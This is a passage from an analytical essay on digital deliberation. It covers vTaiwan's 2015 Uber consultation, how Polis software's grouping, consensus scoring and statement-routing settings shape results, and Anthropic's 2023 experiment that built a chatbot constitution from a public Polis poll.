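Tang's 2016 account, also among Nishio's excerpts, presents the following weeks as a success for the software. Polis showed how far each group accepted the other's statements, so people tried to write statements with wider appeal. At first, 75 per cent of the anti-Uber group backed a call for Taipei's government to cancel the company's registration. A week later, Tang writes, the group had softened this demand, and 87 per cent agreed that the ministry was responsible for actively outlawing unlicensed passenger vehicles.

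The timestamps that Moats and Tseng publish do not fit this story well. The milder statement appears, allowing for translation, to be one of the moderator's ten from 30 June, while the call to cancel Uber's registration dates from 16 July. So the group did not soften its own wording. At most, its members came to prefer an earlier statement, and even that is uncertain because the group's membership was changing as more people voted.

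Moats and Tseng suspect the display may have had the opposite effect. Shortly after the software settled on two groups, comments became more plainly for or against Uber, and they wonder whether participants were responding to the picture of two camps on their screens. They acknowledge they cannot tell whether the picture caused the division or reflected it. Their maps show many people in each group supporting statements popular with the other. Members of the "anti-Uber" group often liked the cheap fares, and members of the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. But the maps leave out negative votes, which would show a real division most clearly.

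The organisers found statements with very broad support. One, from participant Irvin Chen, proposed that the government use the occasion to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality control, so that drivers and passengers would enjoy service as good as Uber's. It won 95 per cent support across the groups. The finding was useful to the ministry, though it did not answer the organisers' question.

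### The meeting of 27 August 2015

The organisers then held a two-hour broadcast meeting with the interested parties. The guests included officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries, three transport academics, members of a youth advisory council, the operator Taiwan Taxi, a Taipei taxi association, and two managers and a lawyer for Uber. Nobody introduced themselves as an Uber driver. According to the transcript on archive.tw, nearly 200 people watched online. Tang gives the attendance as 1,875, a figure Shareable repeats, but this may include everyone who tuned in at some point.

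After the ministry's official spoke for 15 minutes, the chair gave Uber the same amount of time. Taiwan Taxi spoke third and the taxi association fourth. The association's chairman had asked the ministry whether to prepare any materials, and officials had said there was no need, so he brought a simple comparison of his own while the others showed slides.

Tang presented the results of the poll as six recommendations, and acknowledged that some of them conflicted. They included fair regulation that did not protect vested interests, convincing tax payments by Uber, and controls as strict as those on food and medicines. Uber's managers presented the same poll differently, saying that participants supported the sharing economy, that 80 to 90 per cent wanted new regulations, and that safety mattered most to every group. They mentioned that they had picked some of the questions themselves. The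 unsigned analysis on vTaiwan's website has almost the same three headings as Uber's presentation, and does not put tax among its main points. Both versions could draw on real votes, because the poll had 196 statements and whoever summarised it could choose ones that made the public seem impatient with either Uber or the law.

The ministry's position did not depend on either version. Its official said that the facts and the law were clear and that he had no authority to ignore the matter. When asked, he agreed that the ministry had made a determination about Uber, rather than an investigation, before the consultation. Another speaker pointed out that the law would decide whether Uber's drivers were employees, even if 80 per cent of people thought they were not.

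The sharpest exchange was about insurance. Uber had advertised NT$20 million of cover (about US$630,000), and a participant asked repeatedly which company provided it and whether he could see the policy. The chair intervened, saying that the meeting was not a debate and Uber did not have to answer immediately. Uber's lawyer later offered to give the policy to Tsai's office. The intervention kept the meeting civil, but the answer went to the minister instead of the public.

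The minister, Tsai, spoke last and asked for complete figures on Uber's income in Taiwan and a clear statement of who would be responsible if something went wrong. Tsai also said that innovation must not become a way to avoid tax and legal liability. These demands were reasonable, and most of the audience probably shared them, but they came from the head of the consultation when nobody could reply.

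Some of the bargaining was private. Tang describes asking people with connections to the taxi fleets to work out with the economics ministry what the fleets wanted from Uber, and says outsiders did not have to see this. The organisers reached independent drivers through the fleets. Private talks can help people compromise, but the fleets' interests differed from the drivers'. One participant at the meeting cited a news report that drivers earned NT$90,000 a month and kept only NT$30,000 after the fleets took their share.

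Shareable reports that by the end of the consultation, Uber had agreed to encourage its drivers to obtain professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the ministry. The taxi association was willing to work with Uber's taxi-booking service on agreed terms. Taiwan Taxi promised better service if the government allowed fares to vary with demand.

### New taxi rules, then fines

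On 23 May 2016 the government said it would ratify the points of consensus. The transport ministry changed its rules that October to create a new class of taxi. These taxis could be any colour and operators could set their own fares within limits, but passengers had to book online. Moats and Tseng, like most writers on vTaiwan, attribute the changes to the consultation, and the reforms match what participants and taxi firms had asked for. However, 施, an official who worked for the ministry in those years, describes other meetings in a 2022 thesis (*共享經濟時代汽車運輸業管制政策變遷之研究*). The ministry consulted taxi firms, consumer representatives and highway authorities separately in December 2015, and a transport association held another meeting the following June. vTaiwan was therefore one influence among several. The new class was slow to catch on. In 2017 Taiwan had only 650 of these taxis, out of more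 than 80,000 in total.

The new rules did not legalise private cars driven by people without professional licences, the main issue in the original question. The government moved to punish those operations instead. In late October 2016 the cabinet announced agreement on raising the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and in November transport officials said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps, as Fortune (2016) reported. In an open letter to President Tsai Ing-wen, *致台灣總統蔡英文的公開信* (2016), Uber protested that such fines had no precedent anywhere and would hurt more than a million users. The amendment took effect the following January. According to the Control Yuan, the state watchdog, it set fines of NT$100,000 to NT$25 million for unlicensed operators, and in February Uber suspended its service.

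Uber returned on 13 April 2017, this time working with car-rental firms, according to another Control Yuan report. The ministry changed the rules in 2019 to block that arrangement too. Uber then helped its drivers qualify and register as taxi drivers, and Tang now describes Uber as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare.

It is hard to say whether the government followed the consultation or overrode it. In the government's favour, participants had broadly agreed that Uber should pay tax, register and insure, and Tang acknowledged afterwards that UberX had not yet kept its promises to do so. The eventual settlement also looks much like what Uber had offered in August 2015, so the meeting may have identified a workable answer four years early. On the other hand, the poll's most unpopular statement called for Uber's suspension, and the fines had that effect. Many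 participants would have supported a law written specially for ride-hailing platforms, which Uber requested again in *車輛共享合法化* (2016). Many would also have supported the proposal that Jessica Chou, a professor of information management, made in the Taipei Times, to create a new legal category for such services and loosen the controls on taxi fares. The organisers had asked only whether the same laws should apply, so legislators could not clearly tell from the poll how participants wanted different laws designed.

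### What "binding" meant

Berman describes vTaiwan's use of Polis as binding, but then says the government promised either to act on each point of consensus or to explain why it could not yet do so. That is an obligation to respond, like the one CESE described for the French climate convention, and it leaves the decision with the government. In 2015 vTaiwan promised even less, telling participants in its introduction that the organisers would ask the transport ministry for a response and then decide whether to start another stage. The slides on Speaker Deck mention guaranteed official replies within seven days, but none of these commitments required a ministry to change anything.

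Supporters often say that vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues by 2018 and that 80 per cent of them, or about 21, led to government action. The 80 per cent figure seems to come from the project itself. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, without citing a source. The number of issues discussed seems to have been misreported as a number of laws. The 80 per cent figure is also weak evidence of influence. If any government action counts as a success, the Uber case qualifies, even though the action included fines that drove the company out for two months. vTaiwan also chose subjects on which officials were already willing to engage, and some of those reforms would probably have happened without it.

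### Volunteers, and vTaiwan in 2026

The Computational Democracy Project states that a government unit, the Public Digital Innovation Service, runs vTaiwan and that officials from the relevant agencies have to take part. Yang and Bachmann call it citizen-led and decentralised. The chat logs of g0v (2018) support Yang and Bachmann's description, at least for the everyday work. In July 2018 volunteers were meeting on Wednesday evenings to compare draft laws on sharing intimate images without consent. One asked whether they had the stakeholder lists for two focus groups, the first a week away. Another replied the next day that they had written to ask and were waiting.

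An arrangement like this gives volunteers real control over procedure, but it depends on people with jobs continuing to volunteer in the evenings and on a minister who wants the results. In 2015 it had Tsai, who could bring three ministries to a meeting, and Tang, who advised the cabinet, presented the poll results and helped to moderate the meeting. That combination made officials pay attention but left few people able to check Tang's interpretation. Meanwhile the government unit built Join, a petition platform that more than half the population has used, which gave ministries another way to hear from the public.

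By December 2024 vTaiwan was working on a much smaller scale. To gather views on a proposed basic law on AI, it and the Taiwan Network Information Center asked what Taiwan should consider when regulating the technology, a more open question than the one about Uber. Polis sorted the 104 online voters into five opinion groups. Three days after the organisers collected those votes, 44 self-selected participants, some of whom had not voted online, attended a workshop in Taipei.

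Yang and Bachmann, who helped to design the workshop, describe how it restored discussion to a process that had banned replies. The organisers picked out the statements that divided the online groups and arranged them in a decision tree. Participants rated each statement on a five-point scale, listened to people from different groups explain their reasoning, and rated it again. Moderators then asked those who had changed their minds why. The method shows changes of opinion, which the Uber poll could not. But no comparison group rated the statements twice without the discussion, and moderators who ask about changes of mind may encourage them. The organisers also collected no demographic data, so nobody can say whom the 44 participants represented.

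The Computational Democracy Project lists vTaiwan as ongoing, but the 2024 workshop appears to be its latest consultation with published results, and its influence on ministries in 2026 is unclear. Tang still defends the approach. After the Uber consultation, Tang argued that the process mattered at least as much as any product, because unions, scholars, councillors and the press had previously spoken for the public, and everyone else could only protest in the street. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green (2026) apply similar thinking to AI. They want many small systems, including ones for deliberation platforms, that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. In *AI Referees Can Help*, Tang (2026) also argues that public AI referees could move online debate away from whose side people are on.

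By that standard, vTaiwan was fairly open to inspection. Moats and Tseng could trace individual deletions and rewordings at least seven years later, which is far more than most consultations allow. But they needed a data scientist from Polis to reconstruct the daily groups, and they found the problems long after it was too late for participants to act on them.

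## Polis: how software settings shape the result

Polis participants write statements of up to 140 characters and mark each other's statements agree, disagree or pass. The software recalculates its results as they vote. In vTaiwan's Uber poll, this calculation sorted participants into two camps and picked out the statements that both camps accepted. It uses only the votes, not the words, so the Taiwanese organisers could run it in Chinese without adapting anything. The statistical methods are long established, but several settings change which opinions look shared, and participants have little reason to know that these settings exist.

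### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who all worked for the organisations behind the software, describe the method step by step in their paper *Polis*. The software records votes in a grid of participants and statements, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.

The software fills each blank cell with the average vote on that statement, counting agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If 35 people agree, 10 disagree and 5 pass, the average is 0.5, and everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.5. Grossi objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) report in *The Structure of Bridging* that, in a public collection of Polis data, the median conversation has real votes in only 15.5 per cent of its cells. The filled-in values affect only how the software groups people. It uses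 real votes to count how many members of a group agree with a statement.

The software then drops anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. In the Uber poll, this rule and the moderator's deletions left 1,238 participants and 98 statements.

With 98 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 98 dimensions. To draw a map, the software uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then a second line at right angles to it. It plots each participant by their position on those two lines. In the Uber poll, the first line captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the second 6.2 per cent. The software groups participants by their positions on this flat map, so more than 70 per cent of the variation did not directly affect the grouping.

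A subject with many statements also has more influence on the map, because each statement adds a dimension. Suppose a convener seeds a conversation about taxis with ten statements on fares and one on insurance. The map will place people who disagree about fares far apart and people who disagree only about insurance close together, even if they care more about insurance than anyone does about fares.

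People who have cast few votes tend to sit near the centre of the map, because the software fills in most of their votes with averages. To compensate, it multiplies their distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number the person has voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements is moved twice as far out. Small and colleagues disclosed that a bug in this step made the software count deleted statements as ones the person had voted on. In a heavily moderated conversation, the correction almost disappeared, so a moderator could move people on the map by deleting statements those people had never seen.

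Finally, the software looks for clusters. It places a number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best separates people from their neighbours in other groups. The display changes only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. The software never tests whether one group would fit better, so a public that largely agrees will normally still appear as at least two groups.

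Conveners can let participants watch the map while they vote. Small and colleagues say that some audiences, typically younger and better educated, find it engaging while others find it off-putting, but they knew of no study of how it affects voting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that showing people results before they have finished voting opens the method to criticism. Moats and Tseng suspect that the picture of two camps hardened opinions about Uber, which therefore remains a reasonable guess.

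### Scoring agreement across groups

Once it has groups, Polis scores each statement by how far all of them accept it. For a group in which *T* people voted on the statement and *N* agreed, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as

(1 + *N*) / (2 + *T*)

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a handful of early votes from producing extreme values. A pass counts towards *T*, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

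*Group Informed Consensus*, a page in the Computational Democracy Project's official documentation, explains that multiplying across groups protects minorities from being outvoted, because even a small group can keep a statement's score low if it is united against it. It also warns that scores can vary a great deal with the choice of groups.

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and 80 agree with X while 65 agree with Y. The software first divides the voters into groups of 80 and 20. After people vote on other statements, it divides them into groups of 60 and 40.

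| Groups | Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | X | 76 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 80 and 20 | Y | 52 | 13 | 0.41 |
| 60 and 40 | X | 48 | 32 | 0.62 |
| 60 and 40 | Y | 39 | 26 | 0.41 |

For X in the first row, the estimates are 77/82 (0.94) and 5/22 (0.23), and their product is 0.21. With the same votes on both statements, Y leads by a wide margin under the first division, and X does under the second.

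Both divisions could be sensible. In the first, the camps disagree about X, among other things. In the second, they disagree mainly about something else and agree on X. The software determines the main dispute from all the statements in the conversation, so a convener who adds a dozen statements on a new subject could change the score of a statement on an old one. A convener would find it hard to get a chosen result this way, but could easily change a score by accident.

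The software also protects only the minorities it identifies as a group. If five per cent of participants vote alike, they might form their own cluster and be able to hold back a statement, but their objections have little effect if they are placed at the edge of a larger cluster.

Blair and colleagues also point out that, of two statements with the same total support, Polis can give the higher score to one that most of the larger group did not support. Suppose there are groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people support each statement. If 42 supporters come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, 60 per cent of each group agrees and the product is 0.36 (leaving out the added constants). If 30 come from each group, only 43 per cent of the larger group agrees, but all of the smaller one does, and the product rises to 0.43. The higher score may be defensible, because the second statement brings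 together equal numbers from both sides, but few readers of a report on "consensus" would expect it.

Remesh, a commercial platform, instead scores each statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group, which would favour the evenly supported statement. This rule would not solve the problem in the table, because the instability comes from the groups and not from the multiplication. X would score 0.2 and then 0.8 while Y stayed at 0.65, so the higher-scoring statement would still change.

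Blair and colleagues therefore propose a method that doesn't rely on a single set of groups. To score a statement, it divides people by whether they approve of each statement in turn, measures how well the statement being scored does on both sides of each divide, and averages the results. They compared two versions of this method with Polis's score on real data. In 2,836 approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, 47 per cent of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Both new measures ranked him first for bridging divides, while Polis's score ranked him 11th out of 12.

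In a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, each of the three measures ranked a different statement first. The top statement by Polis's score was a prediction that customers would have to pay more and might go out less. By one alternative, it was a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage, and by the other, a description of the policy as a good if imperfect start. A city council that read only the top statement would have formed a different impression of its citizens depending on which measure was used.

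Polis's score was also much less stable when votes were missing. The researchers removed votes from the French data and recalculated the rankings. With fewer than half the votes left, Polis's ranking differed noticeably from the full-data ranking. When they imitated how Polis chooses statements for people and kept only a small share of the votes, its ranking tended to reverse the true order. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* says that missing votes do not stop the algorithms from finding patterns. That is correct, but the patterns may differ from those in complete data.

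These tests are limited because the researchers used elections with 12 or 16 candidates instead of conversations with hundreds of statements, grouped people once at the end instead of continually, and compared Polis with their own measures. Their remedy also depends on which statements a conversation contains, because every statement supplies one of the divisions. The convener can therefore still influence the result, even though the remedy removes the vendor's grouping from the calculation.

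There is less evidence for the common worry that a score rewarding agreement across camps might favour statements vague enough to mean anything, like the "expanding healthcare infrastructure" of Weinberg's story. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link in four Polis datasets between how ambiguous a statement was and the level of agreement in whichever group agreed with it less. Four datasets cannot rule out the effect, but it is evidently not strong enough to be obvious.

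### Which statement comes next

Polis chooses the next statement for each person by a weighted lottery. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, worked through the source code and gives the weight as

priority = [ *a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5)) ]²

Here *S* is the number of responses so far, and *a* and *p* are the shares that agreed and passed, calculated with the same added 1 and 2 as before. *E*, the statement's extremity, measures how far a vote on it moves a person from the centre of the map. The last factor favours new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five responses and 3 after ten, and approaches 1 as responses accumulate.

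The first few people to see a statement therefore have a lot of influence over whether anyone else does. With *E* set to zero for simplicity, the formula gives these weights:

| Responses so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Five agree | 13.5 |
| Five disagree | 0.37 |
| Five pass | 0.01 |

A statement with five passes is about 1,300 times less likely to come up than one with five agreements. People pass on statements that are unclear or off topic, and it makes sense to show those less often. But they also pass on things they know nothing about. Five participants who have never met an undocumented person might honestly pass on the comment about the clinic in Weinberg's story, and Polis would then almost never show it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* acknowledges a version of this problem, noting a debate about whether expert opinions attract passes because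 they use technical language.

The formula also favours agreement over disagreement. Gelauff calculates that with extremity held constant, a statement with ten agreements has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements, and after 30 votes the ratio is 961. A divisive statement can regain some priority through its extremity, but one that nearly everybody rejects will soon stop appearing. This saves participants' time, but the statements they see draw more agreement than the full set, which may overstate how much the public agrees.

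Polis did not use this formula until January 2018. Before then, every statement had an equal chance of being shown, so the formula did not affect the Uber poll. A bug made the chances equal again from March 2025 to July 2026, so anyone who ran a conversation in those months and relied on the published formula was wrong about what participants saw. Gelauff suggests that researchers could measure the weighting's effect by comparing conversations from the affected period with others.

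### What 119 conversations show

Gelauff also searched the web for published Polis data, obtained usable records of 271 conversations, and focused on 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period. These conversations contain almost 6.9 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and lasted 11 days. The sample is not random, because it leaves out conveners who never published their data, and one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the conversations.

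The developer's choices affect how many groups Polis reports. It reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure, and five, its maximum, in three. Gelauff then recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, using the software's own limits. The number stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. But in more than a third of these conversations, the number of groups depended on how the software calculated it, and journalists and officials often begin with that number as if it were a discovery about the public.

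When new votes arrive, Polis adjusts the previous map and group centres rather than starting afresh, which is faster and keeps the display steady. The final groups therefore depend on the order in which people voted and on when the moderator removed things. The files that conveners can download contain every vote but only the final state of the calculation, and Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from them. Repeated runs from different random starting points gave identical groupings in 97.8 per cent of cases, so random chance was not the obstacle.

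The developer also assumes that people agree with whatever they submit. Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements, without asking them. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their opinions of their own statements, and found that in 18.5 per cent of the cases with enough data, the author would more likely have disagreed. Some of these predictions must be wrong, but people do sometimes submit an opinion to see how others respond.

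Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened. These made up 17.6 per cent of the final list in the median conversation and 77 per cent in the conversation with the highest share. Of the votes on conveners' opening statements, 29 per cent were disagreements, compared with 17 per cent for participants' statements. Conveners may have included contentious statements on purpose, to bring out differences. In 61 per cent of conversations, conveners added more statements after voting had begun, usually a few, though one added 1,247.

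Some of these late additions were probably rewordings, because conveners can change a statement only by rejecting it and submitting a replacement. Gelauff found that 9.8 per cent of late additions were near-copies of something a participant had already written, while only 0.2 per cent resembled something a participant wrote afterwards. The records do not show whether any particular pair was a correction, a slanted rewrite or a coincidence. Moats and Tseng faced the same uncertainty over the statement that may have replaced the complaints about Uber.

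Moderation policy is a single setting, but it has an important effect on which statements participants see and when. Under strict moderation, nobody sees a new statement until the convener accepts it. Under the permissive setting, a new statement appears at once and the convener can remove it later. About half of the conversations with a known policy used strict moderation. The software never notifies participants whether the convener accepted their statement, so they cannot check the convener's decisions at this stage.

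Delay can have much the same effect as rejection. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, ran the largest conversation in the collection, with more than 33,000 participants. The first 24 hours brought in 26 per cent of the responses, so a statement that waited a day for approval would have missed those votes. Few of the early voters would have come back to vote on it, since only about 8.5 per cent of participants across the collection returned for a second session.

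Small and colleagues say that Polis aims to shift agenda-setting power from the people running a conversation to those taking part. Gelauff's figures suggest it partly succeeds. Participants wrote most of the statements, but across all conversations only about 45 per cent of those statements reached another participant. A few very large conversations lower that figure, and in the median conversation the share was close to 90 per cent.

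Evidence about what moderators removed is somewhat reassuring. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected statements had attracted more passes but not significantly more disagreement. This is consistent with moderators removing confusing or irrelevant material rather than unpopular opinions. But the comparison leaves out statements that strict moderators blocked before anyone could vote on them, and those are the ones a biased convener would be most likely to block.

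Participation differed with the number of statements available. In 48 conversations, which Gelauff calls exhaustible, participants could vote on nearly every statement, and the median person voted on 93 per cent of them. In 64 open-ended conversations, the median was 15 per cent. People spent the same time on both, a little under four minutes in their first session, but cast 33 votes in the exhaustible conversations and 27 in the open-ended ones. Gelauff suspects that people speed up when they can see the end, but the comparison cannot prove this because different conveners chose the two formats for different audiences. Across the whole collection, people also cast slightly more votes when the list was longer.

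The choice between these formats affects who controls the result. A short list of statements produces nearly complete voting data, so the software has little to estimate, but the convener decides what is on the list. A long list lets participants raise what they like, but the routing formula determines who sees each statement, and the software fills in missing votes with averages. A convener that admits every statement to limit its own influence therefore gives much of that influence to the developer.

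Participants' behaviour also limits what the results can show. Only 15.8 per cent wrote anything. A quarter cast six votes or fewer in their first session, too few to be included in the groups unless they returned or had voted on every statement available. Small and colleagues add that people who arrive early don't see later statements unless they come back, and that early statements collect more votes than late ones.

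### Other summaries of the same votes

Because the votes can be downloaded, a convener does not have to accept Polis's summary of them. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, tested alternatives in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. One summary came from Polis's groups. Another used social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, to pick statements that would cover all perspectives. The third used argumentation theory to pick statements that do not contradict one another within each perspective. When participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) describe a method of the third type in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*.

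That counts against the default, though Venkat measured whether people felt represented, and people can feel well represented by a summary that misstates how many others share their view. Venkat also thinks the winning method needs more theoretical work before anyone uses it in practice.

Even within social choice theory, "representative" has several meanings. A web page that uses the vTaiwan data lets visitors apply 17 selection methods to the 197 statements about Uber and see which statements each method picks. It measures each selection's popularity (the total number of approvals its statements received) and inclusion (the share of participants who approved of at least one of them).

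An invented example shows why these diverge. Sixty people approve only of statements A, B and C, 30 others only of D, and the remaining 10 only of E. A report has room for three statements.

| Rule | Selection | Popularity | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | A, B, C | 180 | 60% |
| Proportional | A, B, D | 150 | 90% |
| Widest coverage | A, D, E | 100 | 100% |

The proportional rule, which Grossi describes, gives a person's first approved statement a value of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, and chooses the statements that give the highest total. Here, a third statement for the majority would add 20 points, while a first statement for the group of 30 adds 30, so D is selected. The coverage rule counts only whether each person has at least one approved statement in the selection, so the ten people who like E get as much space as the 30 who like D.

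In the Uber case, a coverage rule would give a small number of taxi drivers a better chance of having their views appear in the summary than a rule that counts approvals. Eight of the 17 methods on the web page also take account of disapproval, which matters when one camp's favourite statement is the other's least favourite. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the Computational Democracy Project, argues that technologists who say AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. Choosing a scoring rule is one way this happens, because no rule is neutral and the choice settles whether numbers, proportion or agreement between opponents matters most.

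Gelauff recommends that conveners run their own analysis once voting has closed, and say what they are looking for. This would avoid the accidental effects of Polis recalculating its results as votes come in, but a convener could then try several methods and publish the result it liked best. Announcing the method before voting opens would prevent that and take almost no effort.

### What open code and self-hosting solve

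Participedia's *Polis* (2023) says the creators released the code under an open licence in 2016, after requests from Taiwan's government. That was a year after the Uber poll. Anyone can now read the routing formula, and the Computational Democracy Project is a nonprofit that sells no advertising. People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* quotes the strong conclusion that Colin Megill, Polis's founder, draws from this: "We will know exactly what gets recommended".

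The bug of 2025 and 2026 shows that this was too confident. The code was public for all 16 months in which it gave every statement an equal chance. Because the code was open, an outsider could establish what had happened, which would have been nearly impossible with a closed product. But open code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it in time.

The source code is also hard for specialists to interpret, and ordinary participants have little hope of checking it. Blair and colleagues report that the published description and the code differ on extremity. The description uses a hypothetical participant who agrees with the statement, while the code uses one who disagrees. However, Gelauff notes that the Polis database stores agreement as −1 and disagreement as 1, the reverse of the files that researchers download. The code may therefore match the description, and Blair and colleagues may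 have misread the sign.

A government that self-hosts Polis runs the software on its own servers, so it can keep participants' data away from an outside vendor, fix bugs itself and carry on if the vendor closes. Finland and the UK's Department for Education have had their own versions. Non-governmental organizations have also used Polis, including Anthropic for a consultation about its own AI. But self-hosting concentrates power, because the convener becomes the operator and can change the formula without telling anyone. There is no public index of Polis conversations, so outsiders may not know that a consultation took place or which version of the code it used.

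Neither measure covers the routine decisions conveners make during a conversation. The downloadable files do not record when a moderator accepted or rejected a statement, whether the settings changed partway through, or which statements the software showed to whom. Gelauff wants platforms to log this information. A log would let an investigator see, for example, that a convener had approved one side's statements within minutes and left the other side's waiting for three days.

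### Adding a model that reads the words

Language models would add a component that works on the text itself. In 2023 Small and several co-authors published a paper on the opportunities and risks of using them with Polis for facilitation, moderation and summarising. Each of these tasks involves decisions that the people running a Polis conversation have normally made. Polis's score lets every recognised group hold a statement back, but a model's summary has no such rule unless the operator writes one into the system prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models' summaries served people with minority views less well.

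The attraction of language models is that they save labour. Megill, quoted by Revel and Pénigaud, has said that reporting has always been a bottleneck for Polis, because moderating a conversation takes a lot of work and the results are dense. His remark appeared in a post by Jigsaw, a Google unit that has been using language models to summarise large online conversations. The grouping and routing that Gelauff examined in August 2026 still used only votes. The related platforms Agora and Finland's Voxit have instead replaced Polis's calculation with an independent version called Red Dwarf. Agora also lets participants, rather than the software, choose the order in which they read statements.

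Grossi argues that nobody can replicate the computation behind a particular language model output, and so advises caution about using these models in high-stakes deliberation. Grossi would often prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it did the job less well. But Polis uses simple algorithms, and Gelauff still could not reproduce its groups. Polis's developers could fix this by saving each step of the calculation. With a language model, an investigator would need the same model, prompt and settings, and could still get a different summary of the same votes.

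## Anthropic's public constitution: a company consults people about its own product

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. It then trained an experimental model on their answers. Anthropic was the convener, model developer and operator, and it alone would decide what to do with the result.

Anthropic trains its models partly by a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, a grader model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the new model learns to produce responses like those picked. Anthropic's employees had written the 58 principles then in use, borrowing from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes, from Apple's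 terms of service. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the experiment, acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values.

### Who took part and what they could ask for

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had been testing ways for the public to influence AI development. The two considered recruiting through social media or AI affinity groups, but chose a representative sample of US adults. A survey company, PureSpectrum, found 1,002 people to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them by race.

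The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had produced confused and off-topic statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues assume in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the project, that the screen did not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product is a much lower bar than reading and talking about it, so the participants probably represented people already interested in AI.

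In the instructions, the organisers told participants that they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and promised them a part in decision-making at "a leading AI lab", which the opening text did not name. The first statement was true of the experimental model, but the opening text did not mention that Anthropic was free to leave Claude's own constitution unchanged.

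Anthropic and CIP had agreed to reject participants' statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, along with any about what the product could do. They rejected one participant's proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI. The proposal concerned who gets access to the technology, which many people would consider at least as important as how the chatbot behaves. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions.

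### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements and kept 275, about a quarter of them. Many of the others were presumably duplicates, and CIP tried to reword unclear statements before deleting them. Anthropic published the data from before and after this processing, so outsiders can check the deletions. The published totals are slightly inconsistent. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is an average of 38, and the two opinion groups that Polis found have 1,094 members in total. Some figures probably include people whom the organisers later removed as invalid.

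The organisers ranked the statements by Polis's score for agreement across groups and worked down from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many, and they feared that training might fail on a text of a very different length. The number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to 85 per cent agreement in both groups. The median statement scored 0.70, or about 84 per cent in both.

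The smaller group could keep a statement out by opposing it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. This veto removed most of what people argued about. The organisers had labelled eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalised communities and historical injustice. Only one of the eight, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final text. The final text includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Some principles also conflict. One favours conversation "without filter" and another favours the response that is "least scary". Nobody voted on which should prevail, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

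Two people from CIP and two from Anthropic turned the selected statements into the constitution. They merged similar statements, reducing ten about objectivity and bias to four, to avoid giving extra weight to ideas that several people had submitted without seeing each other's versions. They weren't sure this was the right choice, because keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. Anthropic's own constitution had no such limit on repetition and used the word "harmless" six times.

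The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They considered a template that would have quoted the public's words unaltered, but rejected it because they knew the established style worked in training. The rewording could change what a rule did. When the researchers asked the finished model for a very scary story about death, it declined, which they connect with the "least scary" principle. People who wanted a chatbot that was not frightening may not have meant to rule out scary stories, but the process had no step where participants could check the reworded rules and say so.

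### How much of it came from the public

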